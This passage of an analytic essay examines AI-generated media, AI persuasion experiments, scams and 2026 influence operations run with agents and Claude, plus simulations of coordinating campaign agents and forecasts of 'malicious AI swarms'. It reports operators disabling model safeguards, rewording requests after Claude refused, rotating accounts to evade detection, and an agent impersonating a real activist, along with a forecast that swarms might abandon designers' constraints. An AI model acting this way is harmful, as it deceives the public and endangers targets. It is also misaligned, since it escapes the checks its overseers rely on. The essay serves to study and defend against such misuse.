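The CSIS brief is based on an experiment that Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024) report in *As Good As A Coin Toss*. They asked nearly 1,300 North Americans aged 18 to 85 to distinguish real images, recordings and videos from AI-generated ones. They made all the fakes with publicly available tools so that they would resemble what people might see or hear online. Participants were right 51.2 percent of the time on average, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

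| Type of media | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Images | 49 percent |
| Silent video | 51 percent |
| Audio | 54 percent |
| Video with sound | 55 percent |

The most convincing fake image was a portrait of a person who doesn't exist, and only 10.7 percent of participants recognised it as fake. Participants were less accurate when the speech was in a language they didn't know, and older people did worse than younger ones on clips with sound.

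In a more recent test, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed people 18 real videos and 18 from newer generators. Average accuracy was slightly better, at 60 percent, but the two experiments used different clips and participants, so the difference doesn't show that people are improving. Participants in the newer test also frequently took nature footage to be AI-generated. If the town's power station really did catch fire, the same confusion could lead some residents to dismiss a genuine photograph. CSIS reports that people increasingly reject authentic media in this way.

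Experiments of this kind remove most of the clues that people use in daily life. Carlyon cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which participants put the chance that a convincing video of Vladimir Putin was artificial at 70 percent, while the leading detection program put it at 8 percent. Unlike the program, the participants could consider whether Putin would behave like that. But people who join an experiment on fakes are looking for them, which people scrolling through their phones usually aren't. These experiments establish that appearance alone is a poor guide, but they don't measure how often a particular fake would fool people in a particular town.

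### Whether AI changes minds and behaviour

In a 2023 footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier said that chatbots might one day form relationships with people at scale and then feed them misinformation, but they set this aside as entirely speculative. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) notes reports that AI systems already chat by text with ordinary people on behalf of political campaigns and covert influence operations. The AISI-supported study measured how persuasive such conversations can be.

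The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether it was a person or an AI system, and rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between each group's final agreement and the control group's, after adjusting for participants' initial ratings.

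The contest was designed to be hard for the AI systems. Besides ordinary online workers, the human side included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had three weeks' notice and spent about eight hours on paid research. Prizes were worth up to £1,000.

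| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then received about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

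The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false, which helps an operator whose stories about the power station are invented.

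In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, while one with a professional canvasser increased it by less than 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Most of the change in attitudes didn't last. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments. Among them, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The conversations about the charity had no detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

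These results are strong evidence about the effects of a conversation but much weaker evidence about those of a campaign, because the researchers paid people to take part. Few residents of the town would spend 14 minutes discussing energy policy with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point, and add that platforms' identity checks may keep AI systems from reaching their targets and that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness in mass campaigns. In the formula's terms, they found a large effect per viewer under conditions that would probably keep the audience small.

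In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it, a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller. In two survey experiments with over 10,000 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. In one of the experiments, a little over half of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. Including the cost of getting voters to engage, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. They still thought chatbots posed no substantial threat at the time, because a campaign could get far more exposure by buying advertising than by persuading voters to talk to a chatbot.

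Chen's and Hackenburg's teams disagree about whether AI is better than people at persuasion, which may be partly because their chatbots wrote different amounts. In Chen's experiments, the chatbot typically wrote fewer than 300 words in the whole conversation, about as many as Hackenburg's AI systems put into a single reply. Chen's team also used older models and compared them with videos instead of live human persuaders.

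The operator's time used to matter most in conversation. A person can hold about four 14-minute conversations an hour, so a propagandist who wanted to argue with 10,000 residents needed a large staff, any of whom might have refused or talked to a journalist. A program can hold many conversations at once, mainly for the cost of computing, so the operator no longer needs a staff, though the audience still has to be willing to talk.

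### Harms that need only one willing person

A campaign has to influence thousands of people slightly to swing an election, while a fraudster needs to influence one person strongly. One company lost $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer, according to Digital Watch's *The rise and risks of synthetic media*. In the formula, the audience for that call could be a single employee, and the effect of convincing that employee was the $25 million loss.

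The audience limits that restrain propaganda are much weaker for scams. A scammer doesn't have to compete for attention, because people answer their phones and read messages from their bosses. The scammer also doesn't have to change anyone's opinion. An employee who already follows the finance chief's instructions only has to mistake a fake voice for the chief's. The CSIS experiment is more worrying than its average score suggests, because telephone scams often target older people and older participants were worse at recognising fake audio.

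A scammer can afford to fail almost every time, because trying again takes very little time or money. CSIS put the cost of more than 1,000 personalised phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) at under $10, or about a cent each. Losses in the AI-related complaints that the FBI received for 2025 average roughly $40,000 per complaint, although a few very large investment losses may account for much of that.

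CSIS also suggests why fraud has grown so much faster than political deception. People adopt AI where it gives them a clear advantage over older methods. AI adds little to spreading a false story, because a person can put a misleading caption on a real photograph, as Kapoor and Narayanan found, but there is no equally easy way to sound like a particular person's grandchild without it. Influence operations have borrowed the fraudsters' method. An impersonator used live face-swapping software to pose as the mayor of Kyiv in video calls with several European mayors. The deception needed an audience of only a few people.

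The reassuring studies of elections leave these harms out. Kapoor and Narayanan found four financial scams among their 78 cases and set them aside, partly because a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing. They also list sexual images made without consent among the real dangers of AI. Simon, Altay and Mercier worry that alarm about misinformation could draw attention away from scams, identity theft and non-consensual pornography. A defender of premise (3) can't apply these studies' conclusions about politics to a cloned voice on the telephone.

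Sexual images are even harder to limit through the audience, because they do harm even when they fool nobody and can humiliate the person in them without spreading beyond one school. Digital Watch describes teenagers who need only a smartphone and a popular app to turn a classmate's bat mitzvah photograph into a realistic fake nude. The app is a plain generator, like the one that made the image of the burning power station.

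The limits that come with needing a human operator all apply to pupils, but they have little effect. A pupil needs a motive, but a grudge or a wish to impress friends is enough, and both are common in schools. Making the picture takes minutes. The risk of being caught may be considerable, since classmates often know who made the picture, but teenagers tend not to weigh criminal penalties. Some schools have begun to teach consent and digital ethics instead of relying on warnings about the law. If the 2.2 percent rate from the ten-country survey held in a town of 50,000 people, 1,100 of them would be victims.

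Premise (2) is fully true of these images, because a person chose the victim, supplied the photograph and asked for the result. Requiring a person still doesn't keep the number of images low, because so many people meet that requirement. A developer can build the app to refuse such requests, and the police can look for whoever made them. Both measures depend on somebody taking them, and the police usually act after the picture has gone round the class.

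## Influence campaigns that people order and agents carry out

Large influence operations used to need many paid staff. Before the 2016 US presidential election, staff of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posed as Americans online. The US indictment of the company in February 2018 alleged that it employed hundreds of people, more than 80 of whom were working on the project aimed at the United States by July 2016. They posted in day and night shifts to match American time zones, while other departments handled graphics, data analysis, search rankings, computing and finance. By September 2016 the wider programme, which also targeted audiences in Russia and elsewhere, had a monthly budget of over $1.25 million.

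On the imagined fake news page, one operator with an agent does most of these jobs. Several real campaigns began to resemble it in 2026. The most striking report of them relies on anonymous officials. An AI company caught the best-documented campaigns, sometimes before they had built an audience.

### The campaigns tied to Iran, China and Israel

The New York Times reported on 18 September 2026 that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents to run a new kind of influence campaign. According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the article, the operators started with open-weight Chinese models. In most cases they switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from opening a fake account or manipulating an online discussion. They then built agents on these models and deployed hundreds of them. The agents opened networks of accounts on Instagram,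 Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events.

US officials who were not authorised to speak publicly told the New York Times that this was one of the first times agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening the accounts to coordinating their messages. The newspaper's sources also described the campaigns as crude. Investigators concluded that states had backed the Chinese and Iranian campaigns and that private companies were behind two Israeli ones. A Turkish summary, *NYT, İran, Çin ve İsrail'in yapay zekayla etki kampanyası yürüttüğünü iddia etti*, notes that the newspaper gave no details of the Chinese campaign's scope.

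Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the newspaper that open models allow a new level of autonomy. No AI company can cut off an operator who runs one privately, though social media platforms can still delete the fake accounts.

Meta has confirmed part of the story about Iran. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), published three weeks before the New York Times article, reports that Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts linked to people in Iran. The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta, posted anti-Republican memes, and tagged journalists and politicians. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram meme pages. The Times described the same kinds of false identities, the same politics and nearly 80,000 followers, so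 the two reports almost certainly concern the same campaign.

The reports differ on how much of the work AI did. Meta told Axios that the operators used AI to create some of the content, including memes, and Axios does not mention agents. A few people could run 35 accounts by hand. Meta's evidence therefore supports the claims about the campaign's origin and following, but the claim that agents ran it from start to finish depends on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

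Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the source of the Iranian figures, gives mixed evidence on automation. The New York Times quotes it as describing a "technically significant development", in which AI is part of automated systems that make and distribute content with little human help. But the report also states that Meta has not yet seen hostile groups use agents extensively at scale, and that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still prevent full automation. Both statements could be true if a few groups were experimenting while most worked as before.

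The company named in the Israeli case is IntelEye, founded in Tel Aviv in 2023 by former employees of NSO Group, a spyware maker that the United States has blacklisted. A US security official told the newspaper that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts that replied to posts about Israel's October election. Some of their content supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposed him. The allegation has been denied.

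Maor Sellek, a co-founder, replied that IntelEye does not run influence campaigns and had been doing defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), he said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, and the agents had little success with their comments.

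Sellek also said the model itself had chosen the topics and written the texts, according to the Israeli news site Ynet's *"צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין, החשש בארה"ב*. He conceded that IntelEye should have told the platforms about the experiment. A Meta spokesperson said the activity appeared to be a coordinated attempt to create fake accounts on several platforms, and that Meta's automated systems had removed most of the accounts.

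Sellek and the US official disagree about where the accounts came from. If IntelEye bought them, its agents did not handle every stage, because somebody else had already opened the accounts and got them past the platforms' checks. There is certainly a supply of ready-made accounts. Meta found about 575,000, mostly dormant, that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to store until they were old enough to look genuine.

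IntelEye's motive is unclear from the content. Posting for and against Netanyahu would fit either an experiment or a company building a service to sell to either side. If Sellek is right, nobody involved wanted to influence the election, just as nobody at AISI wanted to deceive software maintainers, but Israeli voters would have seen the same comments whatever the motive.

### Three operations that used Claude

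Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic could see what the operators asked Claude to do, so it could separate the people's work from the model's more precisely than an outside investigator. It could not see what happened after the material left its service, so it relied on public posts, other companies' data and outside researchers for that. It chose its most notable cases, so they are not a representative sample of influence operations.

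One person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh ran the simplest of the three most automated operations. This person wanted to promote the Awami League, a party that lost power in the 2024 uprising, and to discredit its opponents. A program named fake_news_3.py sent requests to Claude, and each batch produced 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, or about 100 batches. At an hour per story, a person working full-time would have needed more than seven weeks to write the stories alone.

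Other software stored the output and turned it into audio and video, and a second script queued the videos for YouTube weeks ahead. The operator planned to use the material in Facebook, YouTube and TikTok livestreams for rural supporters with limited literacy. Claude can't make images, so the operator probably used another company's model to turn the descriptions into images. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection.

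In their notes, the operator called the output fake news, asked for it to be "hot and aggressive", and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no evidence that the Awami League directed or paid for the work.

This was a workflow rather than an agent, because Claude invented the details of the stories but did not decide what to do next. The program still removed most of the daily labour, which suggests that an operator who wants to produce a lot of content doesn't need a very capable agent.

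The Malaysian operation used Claude mostly for engineering. Anthropic traced it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that was selling a platform for manipulating elections. Claude helped build a system that profiled voters in all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies, using census data and millions of voter records. The system focused on race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive subjects. Claude Code also built dashboards for managing about 1,000 fake X accounts. The software made each account behave normally for a while before using it, and regularly changed the technical details that might reveal a common owner.

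A customer could set the number of artificial views that a politician's posts should receive. Anthropic saw one request for a million views on the prime minister's account. The platform's dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official, but Anthropic couldn't verify numbers that came from the seller's own software. Even accurate counts of artificial views wouldn't show how many people read the posts. Artificial views might attract real readers by making a post look popular, but there is no evidence of how often this happened.

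The platform also ran a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse. Its software collected genuine Malaysian reports, had Claude rewrite them several times, and published the results under invented bylines. The site also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media without naming the sources. The operators had Claude write dossiers with false allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude refused some requests and identified one dossier as material for political defamation. The refusals slowed the operators, but they reworded their requests in milder language and continued.

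The third operation most resembled the fake news page. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and to its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). At least four of the people involved worked for official NCRI media outlets. They used an agent platform named Viktor, which ran on Claude and kept long-term memory files in each workspace. The files held approved sources, banned words, rules for managing accounts and advice on avoiding detection. One person added the MEK's founding doctrine for the others to use. With these instructions, the agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session.

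The operators also used the agent to impersonate a real activist. They had it copy the man's Telegram account and read roughly 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, then told it in Persian that it was now him. The agent held live political conversations with his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. On one occasion the impersonation accounts sent an invented breaking-news headline to more than 30 people at once.

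The operation's operators also collected data from over 500 social media channels and sorted people in Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. They analysed about 52,000 archived messages and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of individuals. An automated system ran networks of Instagram accounts whose early posts avoided naming the Mojahedin, so that the accounts would look independent. The group produced videos of AI-generated people who looked like average Iranians and endorsed the NCRI president's political programme.

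Despite this automation, people still managed the operation. A committee approved material, content correctors reported to managers, and the operators repeatedly referred to their contract. Anthropic thinks central direction was likely but couldn't verify it. People decided whom the agent would impersonate and what the movement wanted from the conversations, and the agent then wrote the messages it sent to the activist's contacts.

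### Russian newsrooms that kept their editors

A fourth case shows the same model in a more traditional role. Anthropic removed four accounts whose users had used Claude to help produce content for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used it to turn news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. A contractor supervised by a Sputnik presenter used it to write Spanish articles for Latin American readers. An employee of a state-owned broadcaster used it to write captions, headlines and voiceover scripts, at least one of which went on air.

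Claude worked like a sub-editor in these operations. People supplied the sources and the political line, and an existing newsroom published the results. In one case, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed. One person could produce far more than before, but an editor could still have rejected any article. The Bangladeshi program had no such editorial check once its operator had set it up.

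The same former editor spread false claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election, so editorial control did not make the output more honest.

### How far the campaigns spread

Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases on the Breakout Scale, a measure of how far an influence operation gets beyond the accounts that its operators control. Ben Nimmo, an investigator of such operations, introduced it in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution. It has six categories:

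- **Category One:** the material stays in one community on one platform.
- **Category Two:** it reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without leaving its original community.
- **Category Three:** it spreads through several communities on several platforms.
- **Category Four:** media outside the social platforms, such as newspapers or radio, carry it.
- **Category Five:** celebrities amplify it.
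- **Category Six:** it leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or contains a call for violence.

| Operation | Who ran it | Claude's main work | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political posts in Kenya | One unidentified operator | Turning talking points into batches of 50 tweets | One |
| About 70 fake news sites on six continents | A French advertising agency | Writing and rewriting articles | Two |
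| Malaysian election platform | An Istanbul technology company | Building software, rewriting news, writing dossiers | Two |
| Shared agent aimed at Iranians | People linked to the MEK and NCRI | Impersonation, profiling and posts | Two |
| Bangladeshi fake news | One operator | Inventing headlines and stories | Three |
| Iranian "soft war" campaigns | Three state-aligned institutions | Writing doctrine, plans and tailored messages | Three |
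| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | One operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Writing briefings, testimony and files on critics | Three |
| Radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking operator | Writing scripts and posts, scoring staff | Four |
| Russian state-media desks | Four individuals | Writing articles, captions and scripts | None given |

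In the highest-rated operation, a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui supplied topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts. Radio Lengo Songo, which the Wagner Group had created and funded in 2017, broadcast the material every day, and local news outlets also carried it. Anthropic concludes that, in its cases, content had the widest genuine reach when state media distributed it. The automated operations had no comparable outlet, and most of the material Anthropic found attracted little or no genuine engagement.

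These ratings probably understate what the automated operations could have done, because Anthropic often finds an operation while people are still planning it and bans the accounts. For example, it stopped the French agency's network before the network had built a real audience. An operator using an open-weight model would not face this interruption, though platforms might still catch the accounts later.

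Some individual ratings are also open to doubt. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi campaign in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels across three platforms. But Anthropic could not identify all the channels and found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond them. Category Two might fit Nimmo's definitions better.

A low rating doesn't mean a low risk to the people an operation targets, either. The agent that posed as an activist may have talked to only a few dozen people, but they would have spoken more freely to someone they thought was a friend than to a stranger. Its operators were also collecting arrest histories and psychological profiles. Someone in Iran who said too much could face serious consequences if the records reached the authorities. Anthropic makes a related point about the hacking cases in the same report, where a person directed every step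 of several of the most serious intrusions.

### Campaign agents in a simulation

Real campaigns rarely leave enough evidence to show how their agents coordinate. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, studied this in a simulated social network modelled on X, with 50 accounts all run by the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign agents with instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles taken from Twitter accounts active during the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's politics and half against.

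Each simulation lasted 50 rounds. In a round, an agent saw recommended posts and could write, comment, share or follow. The researchers ran three settings, three times each:

- In the common-goal setting, the campaign agents knew the goal but not who their teammates were.
- In the teammate setting, they also had a list of the other campaign agents.
- In the voting setting, they held a private discussion every five rounds as well. Each agent proposed three tactics, and a separate agent combined the proposals into a ranked list of five for everyone to follow.

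| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Share of their comments that went to teammates | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

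Knowing who their teammates were made the agents cooperate about as closely as voting did. When agents explained why they shared a post, they mentioned that teammates had already supported it or that it had attracted attention before. The tactics they proposed in the voting setting, such as promoting successful posts and agreeing on key phrases, resemble those of real campaigns.

Campaign agents that didn't know their teammates still chose them in 82 percent of re-shares, which may be more surprising than the rise to 96 percent. An agent choosing at random among the 49 other accounts would pick a teammate about 18 percent of the time. The secret hashtag probably helped, since early in a run any post that contained it had to come from the campaign.

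The cause of the rise is less clear. Orlando and colleagues write in the main text that the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordination, and they attribute the change to awareness of teammates. But their appendix describes the prompt in the teammate setting as adding "explicit instructions for coordination", so some of the increase may have come from the agents following those instructions. The researchers also did not test the re-share figures for statistical significance because they had only three runs per setting, although the results varied little between runs.

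The university publicised the study in Ballon's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), whose full headline ends with "Without Human Direction". The article explains that a government, political operative or other bad actor sets the goal and chooses the team of agents. The Washington Times (2026) also reports the researchers' caution that a person must do both. The headline is accurate in that the agents chose each post, but the researchers chose the purpose and wrote it into every campaign agent's prompt. People therefore directed the whole campaign in the sense that matters for premise (1).

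The ordinary users in the simulation were also agents, so when one shared the hashtag, no voter had changed their mind about a candidate. Even within the simulation, the better-coordinated campaigns got more re-shares but did not reach a more varied audience. According to Ballon, the researchers later repeated the study with 500 agents and found consistent results. Adding more simulated users would still not show how people respond. The experiment is good evidence that agents with a shared order need little supervision to act together, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they can persuade people.

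### Labour, skill, motive and reach

The Internet Research Agency had more than 80 people working on one country, mostly in one language. The French advertising agency in Anthropic's report used a single Claude account to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It published them on some 70 fake news sites, each with a matching X account, and promoted them through more than 250 other accounts. The Bangladeshi operator worked alone. Neither operation did everything the Russian company did, since its staff also bought advertising and persuaded Americans to attend real rallies. But the routine work of writing and posting mostly no longer requires a large staff.

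Not every propagandist has replaced people with agents. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication less slop*, a summary of the contractor's own monitoring data, reports that Russian and Chinese fake accounts halved their output between 2024 and 2026. The number of such accounts on X stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and the company saw no wide use of agents to create new ones. It thinks the operators are using AI to improve their posts rather than to produce more of them. An operator with an established staff may have little use for extra posts, especially if platforms can find repetitive accounts more easily.

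AI has also reduced the skill an operator needs. The contractor who wrote for Sputnik's Latin American readers could get polished Spanish from Claude, and the Turkish company could have it build software for a country on another continent. One operator in Anthropic's report was preparing a course to teach others the method. Operators still need some skill. The Bangladeshi operator had to connect several programs and keep 29 accounts in use, but that takes much less skill than running departments for graphics, data analysis and computing.

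People still supplied the motive in every case that investigators have described, though often the motive was only money. The French agency rewrote the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences, depending on who was paying. The Kenyan operator used the same template for political messages and retail brands. Customers no longer need to build their own operation, and the companies that sell influence don't need to care about the cause. Only people with a motive will order a campaign, but more of them can now afford one.

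In the formula for harm, agents have mainly increased the number of items each person can make, while reach has been harder to automate. The Iranian meme accounts gained nearly 80,000 followers, but Meta judged their reach only "moderate" and found that none of their attempts to work with politicians and news outlets had succeeded. Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people may have seen the Internet Research Agency's posts. That estimate counts possible exposure over more than two years, so it isn't directly comparable with a follower count, but nothing in the 2026 cases suggests that automation alone brings an audience of that size.

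Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) describes Iranian propaganda that spread widely during the war with the United States and Israel. The company, which analyses security threats, concludes that AI sped up what Iran could already do but did not give it new abilities. Iranian diplomats' accounts, which openly posted AI-generated memes, received nearly a billion views in 50 days. Those accounts already had official status and an audience following the war.

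Fake accounts sometimes reached large audiences too. Recorded Future cites an analysis by the firm Cyabra of 47 accounts whose AI-generated videos of American military funerals and grieving families received over 40 million views. Cyabra thinks hundreds of these videos came from only two or three prompts. Someone still had to decide to make them, and because of the war, viewers were already looking for news of casualties.

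## What would change if systems needed less human direction

Operators could stop supervising the campaigns they order, or AI systems could start to pursue their own goals. There is much better evidence for the first change than for the second.

### Swarms with a distant operator

In January 2026 the journal *Science* published a warning by 22 researchers, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

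- keep lasting identities and memories;
- work together towards shared objectives, but vary their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses;
- need very little human oversight;
- can operate on several platforms.

This definition does not require a swarm to choose its own objectives. A single adversary could run thousands of personas and leave the daily decisions to them.

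The fake news page is a single source, so residents can learn to distrust it. A swarm could add accounts posing as a retired engineer, a new mother and a football fan, each with months of ordinary posts before any mentioned the power station. When the woman who drove past reported seeing nothing, several of these accounts could reply, hours apart and in different styles, creating a false impression of agreement. The Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* describes this impression as the central risk in the *Science* article.

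False agreement works because people reasonably give more weight to a claim when independent witnesses support it. Suppose a resident puts the odds of a fire at 1 to 1,000 and doubles them for each independent witness who reports one. Ten such witnesses would raise the odds to 1,024 to 1,000, or about even. If the ten witnesses are actually accounts run by one operator, together they deserve no more weight than a single witness, and the odds should be 2 to 1,000. The resident can't make this correction without knowing that one operator runs the accounts.

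Platforms have usually found fake accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be independent, such as many accounts posting the same text in the same minute. Agents that write differently from one another and post at irregular hours would remove much of that similarity.

A swarm could also test its messages on the public during a campaign. In an A/B test, half the audience sees one version and half sees another, and the sender keeps whichever does better. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms with enough feedback may run millions of small tests like this. But the size of the audience limits what they can learn. By a standard rule of thumb, the number of views each version needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference is

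n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where *p* is the average rate at which readers share the story and *d* is the difference between the two rates. If 2 percent of readers share one story about the power station and 2.4 percent share another, each version needs about 21,500 views. A single test would take most of a town of 50,000 people. If the better story had a 4 percent sharing rate, about 1,200 views of each would be enough. A swarm could therefore discover quickly that one kind of story works much better than another, but it would need an enormous audience to make small improvements.

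In their 2025 preprint *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues acknowledge that swarms can't improve without measurable feedback. They also expect human operators to keep steering the swarms in the near term.

The last mechanism targets AI systems instead of people. If a swarm fills the web with false articles, companies that train models on web text may include them, and the models may later repeat the claims. The *Science* article cites a pro-Kremlin group of sites called the "Pravda" network as a sign that this is already happening. The network duplicates articles across hundreds of domains that are awkward to read and get few human visitors, so it is probably aimed mainly at the software that collects training text.

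### What researchers have observed so far

Nine months after the *Science* article, its first author led a follow-up on the risks in Africa. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, report no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They describe four levels of capability:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary content.
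2. Many artificial personas spread related messages under substantial human direction.
3. Agents adapt their messages and targets to the response and coordinate with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise their intermediate objectives and redistribute the work to keep the campaign going.

Level 4 of the scale is called "goal-revising" and is considered speculative. The goals revised at this level are intermediate objectives, or subgoals, so a swarm that revised them to serve the operator's order better would still be human-directed. Every level of the scale is therefore compatible with premise (1) of the argument from human direction.

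| Mechanism | Already observed | Still a forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting personas | An agent with saved memory impersonated an Iranian activist | Thousands of personas that live in online communities for years |
| Coordination | Simulated campaign agents promoted their teammates' posts | Large groups doing this on real platforms with almost no oversight |
| Live testing | Simulated agents favoured posts that had already attracted attention | Millions of tests on real audiences |
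| False consensus | Networks of fake accounts, some of them automated | A false majority that changes what a large public believes |
| Seeding of training data | Websites that seem built for data-collecting software | Swarms that measurably change what leading models say |

Some direct evidence suggests that seeding could work. Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data. The same research showed that training open-weight models further on such material made them more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. That experiment tested deliberate extra training, so it doesn't show how much publishing many web pages would change a commercial model.

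They expect hybrid campaigns in the near future, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and access to accounts, and AI supplying volume, translation and variety. Models still perform unevenly in many African languages, which makes a fully automated campaign in those languages harder to run but also harder to catch, because moderation software has the same weakness.

Limited internet access gives similarly uncertain protection. About 36 percent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most widely used news source in a survey of 38 countries. A swarm would reach few people directly, but they include many journalists and politicians, whose posts are discussed on radio talk shows. A correction published online may never reach people who heard the false story on the radio.

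In the Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. In their *Science* article, Schroeder, Cha and their co-authors see this as an example of the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI could overcome. Limited audience interest could explain the result just as well. If most users never saw the posts because they had no interest in such accounts, faster production wouldn't have helped. A swarm might reach those users by joining communities on other subjects, but nobody has shown that this works on a real platform.

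### Defences against swarms

The article proposes several layers of defence and describes their weaknesses. Platforms would continuously look for unlikely patterns of coordination, with public audits, but attackers could train swarms to imitate a grassroots movement. Users could switch on an "AI shield" that labels or hides suspicious posts, but a swarm could file false reports against its opponents. Clearly labelled defensive agents could answer false claims, but a government could use them against dissent. Stronger proof that an account belongs to a person would make fake accounts more expensive, but it could also expose whistleblowers who depend on anonymity.

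Schroeder and his co-authors also propose reducing the financial incentive by denying advertising revenue to material that swarms spread. Their proposed "AI Influence Observatory", an international network of researchers and civil-society groups, would publish verified reports of incidents.

They recommend testing detectors on simulated swarms as well, since defenders can't inspect a real one's decisions. Several of the same researchers have since built a simulator, described in *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), and used it to run campaigns on an artificial social network with up to 100,000 agents. They paired each run with a matching one that had no campaign, and measured how much further the simulated public moved towards the campaign's target when there was one. A model assessed each civilian's exposure to a post, and a preset rule turned the assessment into a change of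 belief, so *IO Factory* doesn't claim to estimate real-world persuasion. But the simulator records every step from post to reader, which real platforms rarely let outsiders see.

One forecast in the *Science* article is that large groups of agents might develop their own norms and abandon the constraints their designers set. Such a swarm could stop serving its operator even though no single agent had planned to.

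### Synthetic media as a means to a system's own ends

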